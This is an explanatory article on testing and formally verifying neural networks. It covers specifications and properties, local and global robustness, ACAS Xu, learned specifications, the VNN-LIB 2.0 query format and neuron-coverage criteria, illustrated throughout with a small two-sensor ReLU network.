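# Testing and formal verification of neural networks: what each takes from its specification and how they complement one another

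## What are testing, formal verification and a specification?

Testing and formal verification are two ways to check whether a neural network behaves as it should. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and checks whether each output is acceptable. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the output is acceptable for every input in some region, or to find an input for which it isn't. Engineers used both on ordinary software and hardware long before anyone tried them on neural networks.

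Testing and formal verification both need a *specification* to judge a network against. A specification is a stated requirement that defines which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It is *partial* if it leaves some of the behaviour open. For most tasks that people give neural networks, nobody knows how to write more than a partial specification, and this causes much of the difficulty in testing and verifying the networks.

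### A trained network as a function

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network fits a collection of examples. After training, those numbers no longer change, so the network is a fixed function that takes a list of input numbers and returns a list of output numbers. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) is based on this view. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of every pixel and returns one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score.

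The *weights* are the fixed numbers by which the network multiplies the values that pass through it. A *layer* is one step of the computation. It forms several weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and usually applies a simple function to each result. That function is often *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

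A very small network will serve as the running example. Two sensors measure the same quantity, and each gives a reading between 0 and 1. Call the readings x1 and x2. The network turns them into a disagreement score:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The first layer computes the differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 and applies ReLU to each; the second layer adds the results. At most one difference is positive, and ReLU sets the other to 0, so y equals |x1 − x2|. For example, readings of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. Suppose an engineer has stated one requirement for this network, that y ≤ 0.9 for all readings in range. Later sections discuss whether the network meets this requirement and whether it was the right one to state.

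The subtraction example is useful because we can see at a glance what function the network computes, which is rarely possible with a trained network. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate the difference with two networks that have the same layout of two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), and it is much less clear what function it computes.

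### Testing and the test oracle

A test needs an input and a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the output on that input is right. The oracle can be a label, a rule, a second model or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes this part of testing as a bottleneck, because a person has to judge each output when no automatic oracle exists.

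In machine learning, the usual oracle is a set of labelled examples, and the usual result is the percentage of correct answers. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) points out that the data may misrepresent the problem, in which case the oracle is wrong too. The examples also don't cover inputs that nobody has labelled. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an error as an input on which the network and a human judge choose different classes. Since a person can't judge every test, testers commonly assume that an input very close to a correctly labelled one should get the same label. This rule is easy to apply automatically, but the label it gives is a guess about what the person would have said.

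Testing every input can be infeasible even when the number of inputs is finite and the oracle is perfect. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) gave the example of a circuit in his university's machine that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none.

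A network that reads handwritten digits is harder to check, because it has more possible inputs and no rule of arithmetic determines which images are, say, sevens. A standard digit image has 784 pixels, so even if every pixel were plain black or white, there would be 2^784 images. Testers have to choose a tiny sample, and they often use a *coverage criterion*, a rule that lists what a set of tests must exercise, to guide their choice.

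### Properties, proofs and counterexamples

Formal verification needs a requirement in a form that a computer can reason about. The usual form is a *property*, a single formal requirement with two parts. The *precondition* P describes which inputs the property covers. The *postcondition* Q describes what the output must satisfy. With N for the network, the property reads:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, N(x))

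For the two sensors, P(x) is the condition that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and Q is y ≤ 0.9. This postcondition concerns only the output, but Q can also include x because some requirements compare the output with the input. Albarghouthi's example is a network that predicts the next state of a pendulum, where the predicted state should have no more energy than the present one.

The most studied property is *local robustness*, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for all inputs within a given distance of a reference input c. In the form above, P(x) is the condition that x lies within that distance of c, and Q is the condition that N gives x and c the same class.

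A test evaluates the formula at one x, while a proof covers every x that satisfies P, usually infinitely many. A verifier does this by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once. Both testing and verification can find a *counterexample*, an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. One counterexample refutes the property, however it was found, but even a million passed tests do not prove it.

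Most verifiers search for a counterexample. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, gives the standard formulation, which is to look for an x that satisfies P and violates Q. If no such x can exist, the property holds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of the field's common file format, in which a query is a list of constraints on a network's input and output variables. For the two sensors, the file would bound both readings between 0 and 1 and state the violation, y > 0.9, as a further constraint. A verifier proves the engineer's requirement by showing that no pair of readings satisfies all the constraints.

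A verifier is *sound* if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Some verifiers overestimate the range of outputs a network can produce. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of network decisions, explains that if the overestimate satisfies the property, so does the network, but a loose overestimate can leave a true property undecided.

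Complete verifiers also answer "unknown" when they run out of time. The scoring in the yearly competition for these tools reflects the field's view that a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

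### What a verdict depends on

"Verified" describes a relation between the network, P and Q, not a quality of the network alone. Bollig's second network shows how much P and Q matter.

Suppose someone wants the network to approximate the larger of two numbers. Let the precondition P cover inputs between 0 and 10, and let Q require an output within 0.1 of the true maximum. The test at (3, 2) passes, with an error of 0.049, and so does the test at (4, 9). The output for (4, 93) is off by 0.21, but this is not a counterexample because 93 lies outside the precondition. The property is still false, because at (10, 0) the printed weights give an output of 10.853, and the true maximum is 10. The weights also imply that the counterexamples fill a thin wedge where the second input is small compared with the first. This wedge is about 4% of the square of allowed inputs, so about 96% of random tests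 would pass.

The same network can violate one requirement and satisfy another. With a tolerance of 1 instead of 0.1, the property is true over the whole square, because the error never exceeds 0.853. The property is also true if the tolerance stays at 0.1 but P admits only pairs whose second input is at least as large as the first. Test results depend on the requirement too. The input (10, 0) fails under the original requirement and passes when the tolerance is 1. Under the restricted P, it does not count as a test of the property.

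So neither method can show that a network is correct except relative to a specification. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines a bug as an imperfection that makes existing conditions differ from required ones, so somebody has to supply the required conditions. Bollig doubts that anybody can do so in full for a classifier, because it is incredibly hard to write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, and a person who managed it would probably have no use for the network. People can write down partial requirements, such as robustness or a limit on a score. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think that specification is harder than verification.

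### The case for proofs, and its first complications

In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot argued in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that machine learning relied too heavily on tests. Practitioners measured a classifier's accuracy on a set of examples, but testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that make a classifier fail. If a tester finds n such inputs, at least n exist. Defending against an attacker requires knowing that at most n exist, which passed tests do not establish.

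The argument depends on there being an attacker. A large random sample of ordinary inputs gives a reasonable estimate of how often a classifier fails on such inputs, and Goodfellow and Papernot accepted that this testing is enough for traditional applications. But attackers search for inputs that cause failures, and a model that withstands a fast method of altering inputs may still fall to a slower method that searches more thoroughly. They also conceded that the models of 2017 broke so easily that tests were enough to reveal their weaknesses. Proofs would become worthwhile later, once defences could withstand the known attacks.

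They acknowledged the limits of the verifiers of the day. The first, from 2010, handled networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of fewer than a dozen units. A later system could handle full-size photo classifiers, but only by making assumptions, such as that some units were irrelevant to a given input, and an attacker can violate such assumptions. They had two further objections to local robustness, the only property that even the best verifiers checked. First, nobody can list all the reference inputs around which the class should stay constant, because nobody can imagine all future inputs. Second, the neighbourhoods were small, regular balls, chosen because people agree that everything inside has the same class, while the true region is presumably larger and irregular.

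Two years later, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. It described three ways of dealing with such bugs, adding training to testing and proof.

*Adversarial testing* searches for the worst input instead of sampling inputs at random. In agents that had learned by trial and error, it took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. Agents that on average matched people at navigating 3D mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. However, a weak search can miss failures. Many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

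*Robust training* changes the network. It uses *bound propagation* to compute, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed over a region of inputs, and trains the network so that even these limits satisfy the specification. Since the limits hold for every input in the region, they do not depend on which attacks a tester tries.

For *formal verification*, Kohli and colleagues computed a bound on the largest possible violation of a property. If the bound rules out all violations, it proves the property. They described the method as sound but incomplete, because the bound may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

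This arrangement makes testing and verification less of an either-or choice than they were in the 2017 argument. Researchers can use the same bounds to train a network and then to help prove a property of it, and searching for bad inputs is still useful when the proof attempt fails.

Goodfellow and Papernot called verification a field in its infancy, which is out of date as a description of its speed. The problem is still NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently as networks grow. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), which uses such verifiers to prove explanations correct, credits recent work with substantial gains in the size of problem they can handle. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The two complaints about reference inputs and neighbourhoods are less dated, because both concern the choice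 of precondition, which a faster verifier does not improve.

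## Where do specifications for neural networks come from, and what can they express?

Someone who could write down the full rule for a task would have little use for a trained network, and even a single requirement can be just as hard to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears ahead. Written as a condition on pixels, this requirement would have to cover every position, shape and angle in which a stop sign can appear.

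In industry, teams often write down much less. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020), a report on a research workshop, describes teams that have a general goal and a target score on some standard measure, and that rarely look further once the network reaches the target. A target of 95% correct answers is a kind of specification, but it constrains only an average, not the output on any particular input.

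Every specification discussed below is partial in some such way. They differ in who supplies the missing knowledge and how much of the network's behaviour they cover.

### The main kinds of property

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) classifies the requirements that researchers had placed on networks. The table lists the main kinds. N is the network, and each formula must hold for all x, or for all pairs x and x′.

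| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output relation | P(x) implies Q(x, N(x)) | The disagreement score of two sensors is at most 0.9 for all readings between 0 and 1 |
| Local robustness | distance(x, c) ≤ ε implies class(x) = class(c), for one fixed c | Slight changes to one picture of a 7 leave the prediction at 7 |
| Global robustness | distance(x, x′) ≤ ε implies N(x) ≈ N(x′) | Similar pairs of readings get similar scores, wherever they lie |
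| Monotonicity | x ≤ x′ implies N(x) ≤ N(x′) | A higher income, all else equal, never turns a loan approval into a refusal |
| Semantic invariance | x and x′ have the same meaning implies N(x) = N(x′) | Moving a car within a picture does not change the answer "car" |
| Fairness (one version) | x and x′ differ only in a sensitive feature implies N(x) = N(x′) | Two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision |
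| System-level requirement | at all times, moving implies distance to obstacle > Δ | A car with automatic braking keeps a safe distance |

Most of the other rows are special cases of the input-output relation, with particular choices of P and Q. Local robustness became the standard choice because specifying it requires little knowledge of the task. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that it remains well defined for images and text, where a requirement on the function itself is often impractical to write.

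A robustness specification needs a measure of distance between inputs. For images, the usual choice is the largest change to any single pixel, which is easy to compute but captures only one kind of similarity. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, ask whether an image and a cropped copy of it should count as similar, and whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should. The pixel measure would usually put the image and its crop far apart.

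Global robustness removes the fixed reference input, which makes the meaning of "≈" important. A picture of a 3 can be turned into a picture of an 8 in steps smaller than ε. If "≈" means "the same class" and every intermediate picture counts as an input, the class must stay the same at every step, so the 3 and the 8 must share a class. The same argument applies to any two inputs, so only a classifier that gives all inputs the same class would be globally robust.

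Researchers therefore use looser versions. One compares numerical outputs instead of classes. For example, the sensor network satisfies the requirement that if each reading changes by at most 0.01, the score changes by at most 0.02. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes another version, confidence-based robustness, which allows the class to change only near the boundary between classes.

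#### Properties that compare two runs

A single run can show that the network violates the sensor requirement. Global robustness, monotonicity, semantic invariance and the fairness formula all compare two runs, so a counterexample to any of them is a pair of inputs. Computer scientists call requirements that relate several runs *hyperproperties*.

A requirement on two runs of N can also be written as a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The pair (x, x′) becomes a single input to a larger network made of two copies of N. P then relates x to x′, and Q relates the two outputs. Seshia and colleagues note that such properties are, in theory, not much harder to verify or test than properties of a single run.

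Some notions of fairness don't fit this form. *Demographic parity* requires the probability of a given decision to be independent of the sensitive feature. This is a statement about frequencies in a population, so no single pair of applicants can refute it. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's sensitive feature had been different, and it relies on a causal model. The formula in the table, from Xie and colleagues, changes only the sensitive feature, so it misses discrimination that works through other features, such as a postcode that correlates with race.

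#### Requirements on the whole system

Engineers can often state precisely what a complete machine must do even when they can't do so for its vision network. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues write:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

The symbol G means "at every moment", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. Pixels don't appear in the formula at all.

This requirement is hard to translate into a property of the network, because whether the car keeps its distance also depends on the controller, the brakes and the other vehicles. Some of the vision network's mistakes, such as briefly missing a distant obstacle, are harmless, while others cause a crash. Earlier work by members of the same group derived constraints on the network's inputs from the braking requirement, but these only indicated where to look for counterexamples and did not provide a property that the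 network could satisfy by itself.

Seshia and colleagues suggested describing each scene by its meaningful features, such as which vehicles are present and where. A procedure R, much like the rendering step in computer graphics, turns a scene description s into an image. The robustness requirement then compares scenes instead of pixels:

for all s, s′: s ≈ s′ implies N(R(s)) ≈ N(R(s′))

This is closer to what people care about, but somebody has to supply R and decide which scenes are similar. In 2018, they described work on this as very preliminary.

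### What testers use in place of a written rule

Testers rarely begin with a formula. Their oracles commonly come from labels, a known relation between inputs, or another model. Each is a specification too, even if nobody writes it as one.

A label is the simplest kind of specification. If a person has marked image c as a 7, the property is "x = c implies class(N(x)) = 7". The usual test set for handwritten digits contains 10,000 labelled images, so it gives 10,000 properties, each with a precondition that only one input satisfies.

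A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that a known change of the input should change the output in a known way. For the two sensors, swapping the readings should leave the disagreement score unchanged. A tester can check this at (0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7) without knowing the right score for either, which is the attraction of the method where correct answers are expensive. Devanbu and colleagues propose it as one answer to the missing oracle. As a property, the relation reads:

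for all x, x′ in [0, 1]²: (x′1 = x2 and x′2 = x1) implies N(x′) = N(x)

Swapping the two readings never changes the sensor network's score, because the swap only exchanges the two ReLU terms in the sum. But a network that always returns 0 also satisfies this relation, as does one that returns three times the true disagreement. Both also satisfy a second relation, that doubling both readings should double the score. These relations restrict how outputs vary with inputs, and a tester needs at least one known value to determine the outputs themselves.

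Several rows of the table are metamorphic relations under other names. Semantic invariance is one, and so is the fairness formula.

*Differential testing* compares two models that should do the same job. The reference might be a conventional program that the network replaces, or a simpler model such as a decision tree; Devanbu and colleagues suggest both. It can also be another network trained for the same task, which is how the testing tool DeepXplore gets its oracle. With M for the reference model, the property is:

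for all x: P(x) implies |N(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε

Alberti and colleagues write out a property of this kind for two networks that each take five inputs between 0 and 1. It requires the networks' first outputs to stay within 0.125 of each other.

If the two models disagree by more than any reasonable tolerance, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the comparison alone. Agreement is limited evidence that they are right, since two models trained on similar data can share a mistake. Separately trained networks also usually disagree on some inputs. Xie and colleagues took pairs of small networks trained on digits or traffic signs and tried to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a tolerance between 0.05 and 0.14. Their verifier found a counterexample in every case. The precondition allowed any input, so these counterexamples need not resemble a digit or a traffic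 sign, and we can conclude little from them about how the networks compare on real images.

### Properties written by experts: ACAS Xu

Experts can write useful properties when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. The network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, including the distance between them, angles and speeds. It gives one of five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, or "clear of conflict", which means no action is needed.

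The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated nine properties for the original benchmark. Property 3 requires that, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In the form used here:

for all x: (a1 ≤ x1 ≤ b1 and … and a5 ≤ x5 ≤ b5) implies advice(N(x)) ≠ "clear of conflict"

The limits a1 to b5 express "directly ahead" and "moving towards the aircraft" as ranges for the five measurements. Choosing them takes judgement, because "directly ahead" has no natural cut-off in degrees. But an engineer can judge whether a range of angles is sensible, which nobody can do for a range of brightness values for a single pixel in a photograph.

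Even so, Property 3 is a modest requirement. It doesn't specify which way to turn, and it doesn't restrict the advice for an intruder approaching from the side. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it. The engineers' list rules out particular bad advice in particular situations and leaves the choice among acceptable advice to training.

### Specifications mined from a network's activations

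For images, nobody has a comparable list of situations. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs that a network will receive in operation, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on other inputs. Researchers call this set the *data manifold*. It usually has no precise definition, so people approximate it by small neighbourhoods around the training examples.

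Geng and colleagues examined how well this approximation works on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The largest neighbourhood in the 2021 verification competition allowed each pixel to change by 0.05. In every class, even the two most similar images were much further apart than that. Geng and colleagues therefore report that proofs around all the training images would cover 0% of the test images. Enlarging the neighbourhoods doesn't help, because they soon include images that the network misclassifies.

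Their alternative is to describe a class by what happens inside the network. A ReLU unit is *active* on an input if its output is positive. For the digit 1, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on all training images labelled 1, and compute for each unit the share of these images on which it is active.
2. Choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99.
3. List as "on" every unit that is active on at least a share δ of the images, and as "off" every unit that is active on at most 1 − δ. Ignore the rest.

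The two lists form an *activation pattern*, and an input follows the pattern if every listed unit is in its listed state. The pattern then serves as the precondition:

for all x: (x follows the pattern for 1) implies class(N(x)) = 1

Such a region can be much larger than a neighbourhood. In the sensor network, which has two ReLU units, the pattern "first on, second off" covers every pair of readings with x1 > x2. This is half of the input square, and on that half the score is x1 − x2.

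Lowering the threshold δ adds units to the pattern and makes it stricter. At δ = 1, the pattern includes only units that behaved identically on all the training images of a 1, and 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 follow it, along with eight images of other digits. At δ = 0.99, the number of test images of a 1 that follow the pattern falls to 959, but Geng and colleagues proved that the network classifies every input that follows this stricter pattern as a 1, no matter how far the input is from any reference image.

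That is where the paper's headline figure of 84% of the data comes from, since 959 is 84% of 1,135. The figure applies only to the digit 1, as does the reported proof without a distance limit. For the other digits, 71% to 82% of test images follow the corresponding pattern. This is still a large improvement on covering no test images.

Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with ordinary neighbourhoods. They took seven of the competition's MNIST cases, each with a known counterexample to local robustness. When they added the pattern at δ = 0.99 to the precondition, they proved all seven at a distance of 0.05 and six at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took seven cases with known counterexamples at a distance of 0.012. With δ = 0.9, they proved three of them at 0.12. Each CIFAR-10 proof excluded only one wrong class, following the competition's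 practice.

The network still misclassifies the known counterexamples. The narrower precondition excludes them because they don't follow the pattern, but an attacker can still use inputs that don't follow it. The tenfold increase in distance also overstates the gain, since the proof covers only the part of the larger neighbourhood that follows the pattern, and the distance doesn't measure the size of that part. Lower thresholds can make that part small. For example, on MNIST, only 3% to 14% of the test images of each digit follow the pattern mined at δ = 0.9.

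### Networks as part of the specification

Xie and colleagues return to the stop sign with a different idea. If nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, one can train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and use it inside the property. With f for the network that drives the car:

for all x: g(x) = "yes" implies f(x) = "decelerate"

They call g a *specification network*. The formula now has the simple logical form that verifiers can handle, and the hard part, defining a stop sign, is left to g.

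A specification network can also stand in for the missing definition of realistic inputs. An *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its input, tends to do so accurately on data like its training data and poorly on anything else. Requiring a small reproduction error as a precondition therefore restricts a property to inputs that resemble the training data, so people are more likely to care about any counterexample.

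Xie and colleagues kept the experiments small because their aim was to show that existing verifiers could handle such properties. They used networks with 5 to 35 units in each hidden layer and shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. One property required the main network to predict a class whenever a specification network recognised that class. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied it. For the digit networks, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Another property required high confidence on inputs that an autoencoder accepted as realistic, and every network on both data sets violated it.

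Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, so the many violations are unsurprising. They think the proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images had low resolution. A proof could also succeed because g never outputs "yes", which makes the property true whatever f does. The specification networks for traffic signs had only three hidden layers of five units, so one would want to know how often they recognised real signs before relying on the proof.

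### Is a learned specification right?

Neither method guarantees that the network's answers are correct. An activation pattern comes from the same network that the verifier then checks. If the network has learned to treat some sevens as ones, the pattern for 1 may well include those sevens, and the proof will still succeed. The proof establishes only that the network gives one answer throughout a region. Only someone who knows what the images show can determine whether that answer is correct.

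Geng and colleagues offer a useful consistency check, which is whether any input can follow the patterns of two different digits at once. At δ = 1 they could construct such an input for every pair of digits, so those patterns fail as definitions. At δ = 0.99 they proved that no such input exists. A set of patterns ought to pass this check, but one that passes could still put the borders between digits in the wrong place. At δ = 0.99, for each digit other than 1, between one and four test images with a different label still follow that digit's pattern. The labels may partly explain this, since Geng and colleagues found images with different labels that look alike to people too.

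A specification network, g, provides a check from outside the network under test. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could publish reference networks, so that everyone checks against the same g and someone is responsible for its quality.

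But g is still a trained network, and the evidence for its quality is its performance on labelled examples. A counterexample to the stop-sign property shows only that f and g disagree, and a person has to look at the image to decide which is wrong. So learned specifications extend human judgement from a limited set of labelled images to whole regions of inputs, but they still require that judgement, and their quality depends on the network or pattern used to extend it.

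### What the VNN-LIB format can express

Until recently, the common file format for properties was VNN-LIB 1.0, designed mainly for local robustness. Alberti and colleagues use a single formula to summarise what it could express. The precondition gives each input a lower and an upper limit. The postcondition does the same for each output, and may also require one chosen output to be no larger than certain others. Ladner and colleagues describe how files in the verification competition could also combine several such conditions with "or".

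This is enough for the sensor requirement, ACAS Xu's Property 3 and local robustness, though the files can be long. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, the robustness of an image classifier with ten classes takes one line to write in mathematics and a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

Version 1.0 of the format did not cover many of the specifications in this section's table. It assumed one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express monotonicity, global robustness or agreement between two models. It also could not refer to units inside the network, which activation patterns require.

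Researchers worked around the restriction by merging two networks, or two copies of the same one, into a single file before verification. Roy and colleagues see two drawbacks in this. The verifier doesn't detect when the two halves are copies, so it can't reuse results from one half for the other. The merged file is also not the network that people will run.

Version 2.0, from 2026, lets a query declare several networks and relate them to each other. The swap relation for the two sensors, for instance, becomes the following, after an opening line that gives the version number:

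```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== C[0] A[1]))
(assert (== C[1] A[0]))
(assert (!= B[0] D[0]))
```

The line with "equal-to" declares that both names refer to the same network. As usual, the assertions describe a violation, in which the readings are in range, the second pair is the first pair swapped, and the scores differ.

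A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. It also covers *quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. An engineer can use it to ask whether the compressed network stays close to the original over a whole region of inputs. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to work much faster when they can transfer limits on values from one network to the other.

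Version 2.0 also allows a query to name values inside a network, so users can include an activation pattern in a standard file. Each variable has a declared number type. The type "real" in the example explicitly allows the verifier to reason with exact real numbers, although computers run networks with rounded ones. Version 1.0 left this choice unstated and did not formally define what a query meant. Version 2.0 includes a formal definition, and Roy and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical definitions and proofs, to check that this definition is consistent.

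The community has adopted version 2.0 quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, and that some in the extended track had only that version. The participating tools could read most of these files and fell back on the version 1.0 file when they found a construct they didn't support. This shows that the community has accepted the new format, but it is weaker evidence that verifiers can now handle properties of several networks, since a benchmark that only restates a robustness property in the new syntax also counts towards adoption.

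A version 2.0 query cannot express probabilities, so it cannot state demographic parity. It also cannot refer to a data set, for example to require robustness around every image in a collection. More expressive languages overcome some of these limits. CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built, and a language called Vehicle both let the user write a property once, in something close to ordinary mathematics, and attach a data set to it. CAISAR then translates the property for nine existing verifiers. When a property involves two networks, CAISAR automatically combines them into one, so that verifiers that accept only one network can still check the property.

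## What does coverage-driven testing measure, and does higher coverage find more faults?

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise. The simplest measure is *statement coverage*, the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. It is useful because tests can't reveal a fault in a statement they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with a bug that appears only when the input is one particular number. Random tests will almost never include that number, but a coverage report shows that some statements have never run, and the tester can then look for an input that reaches them.

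Statement coverage doesn't work for neural networks because the program that runs a network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, and only the numbers differ. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and each time they executed 100% of the code. They proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of the network's units, usually called *neurons*, that at least one test activates. The ten inputs activated at most 34% of the neurons in any of the networks.

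Researchers have since proposed many other coverage criteria. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on the subject in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They describe the underlying assumption that tests are more likely to reveal errors if they explore more of a network's behaviour.

### What the criteria count

Write S for the set of neurons, T for the set of tests, and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x. Neuron coverage is then:

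NC(T) = |{n in S : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |S|

The vertical bars mean "the number of", and t is a threshold that the tester chooses, often 0. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires the output to exceed t for all x, but the accompanying text makes clear that one x is enough.)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the CIFAR-10 test images through a 54-layer network and measured neuron coverage of 99.95% at t = 0.3 and 20.36% at t = 0.9.

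*K-multisection coverage* is finer. The tester runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron, low(n) and up(n). The tester then divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = |{(n, i) : out(n, x) is in section i of n's range for at least one x in T}| / (k · |S|)

*Boundary coverage* counts outputs beyond that range, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls the corner-case regions:

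NBC(T) = (|{n : out(n, x) > up(n) for at least one x in T}| + |{n : out(n, x) < low(n) for at least one x in T}|) / (2 · |S|)

Another group of criteria follows *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a standard for avionics software. Suppose a program brakes if an obstacle is near and the car is moving. MC/DC requires tests which show that each of the two conditions can change the decision by itself. In a network, a neuron plays the part of the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes the best-known version, *sign-sign coverage*, as measuring the independent effect of one neuron's sign on the sign of a neuron in the next layer. For a neuron n and a neuron m in the next layer, two tests x and x′ cover the pair (n, m) if:

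- n has different signs on x and x′,
- m has different signs on x and x′, and
- every other neuron in n's layer has the same sign on x as on x′.

Coverage is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. The computation required grows quickly, because the number of pairs grows with the product of the layer sizes.

*Surprise coverage* compares each test with the training data. The *surprise* of an input is a measure of how much the neuron outputs on it differ from those on the training data. The tester chooses a maximum surprise U and divides the range from 0 to U into m buckets:

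SC(T) = |{i : at least one x in T has a surprise in bucket i}| / m

*Neural coverage*, or NLC, uses no thresholds, sections or buckets. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, designed it to measure how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread and how they vary together. It relies on the *covariance* of two neurons, which is the average, over all tests, of the product of their deviations from their mean outputs. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons:

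NLC of the layer = (1 / m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The network's NLC is the sum of the NLC values of its layers. Unlike the other figures, it is not a percentage and has no fixed maximum.

Testers can measure most of these kinds of coverage with an existing tool, DNNCov, which Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. It computes neuron, k-multisection, boundary and MC/DC coverage, among others.

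### Full coverage of the two-sensor network

In the two-sensor network, the hidden neurons are ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and the engineer requires a score of at most 0.9.

The hidden neurons output 0.4 and 0 on the test (0.6, 0.2), and 0 and 0.4 on the test (0.2, 0.6). With t = 0, the two tests together activate both hidden neurons and the output neuron, so neuron coverage is 100%. Both tests pass with a score of 0.4.

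The requirement is nevertheless false, since readings of 1 and 0 give a score of 1. It fails whenever the readings differ by more than 0.9. These inputs fill two triangles in opposite corners of the input square, each with two sides of length 0.1, so their total area is 2 · ½ · 0.1² = 0.01, or 1% of the square. A uniform random test therefore misses them with probability 0.99, and 100 such independent tests all miss them with probability 0.99^100, about 37%.

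Neuron coverage would have helped with a different fault, such as the second layer mistakenly multiplying the second hidden neuron's output by 5. The test (0.6, 0.2) would still give 0.4, because that neuron outputs 0. A tester with only this test would see that the second neuron had never been active, and might add (0.2, 0.6), which would give a score of 2 and expose the fault. The actual violation, by contrast, occurs when a neuron that the tests have already activated takes a larger value.

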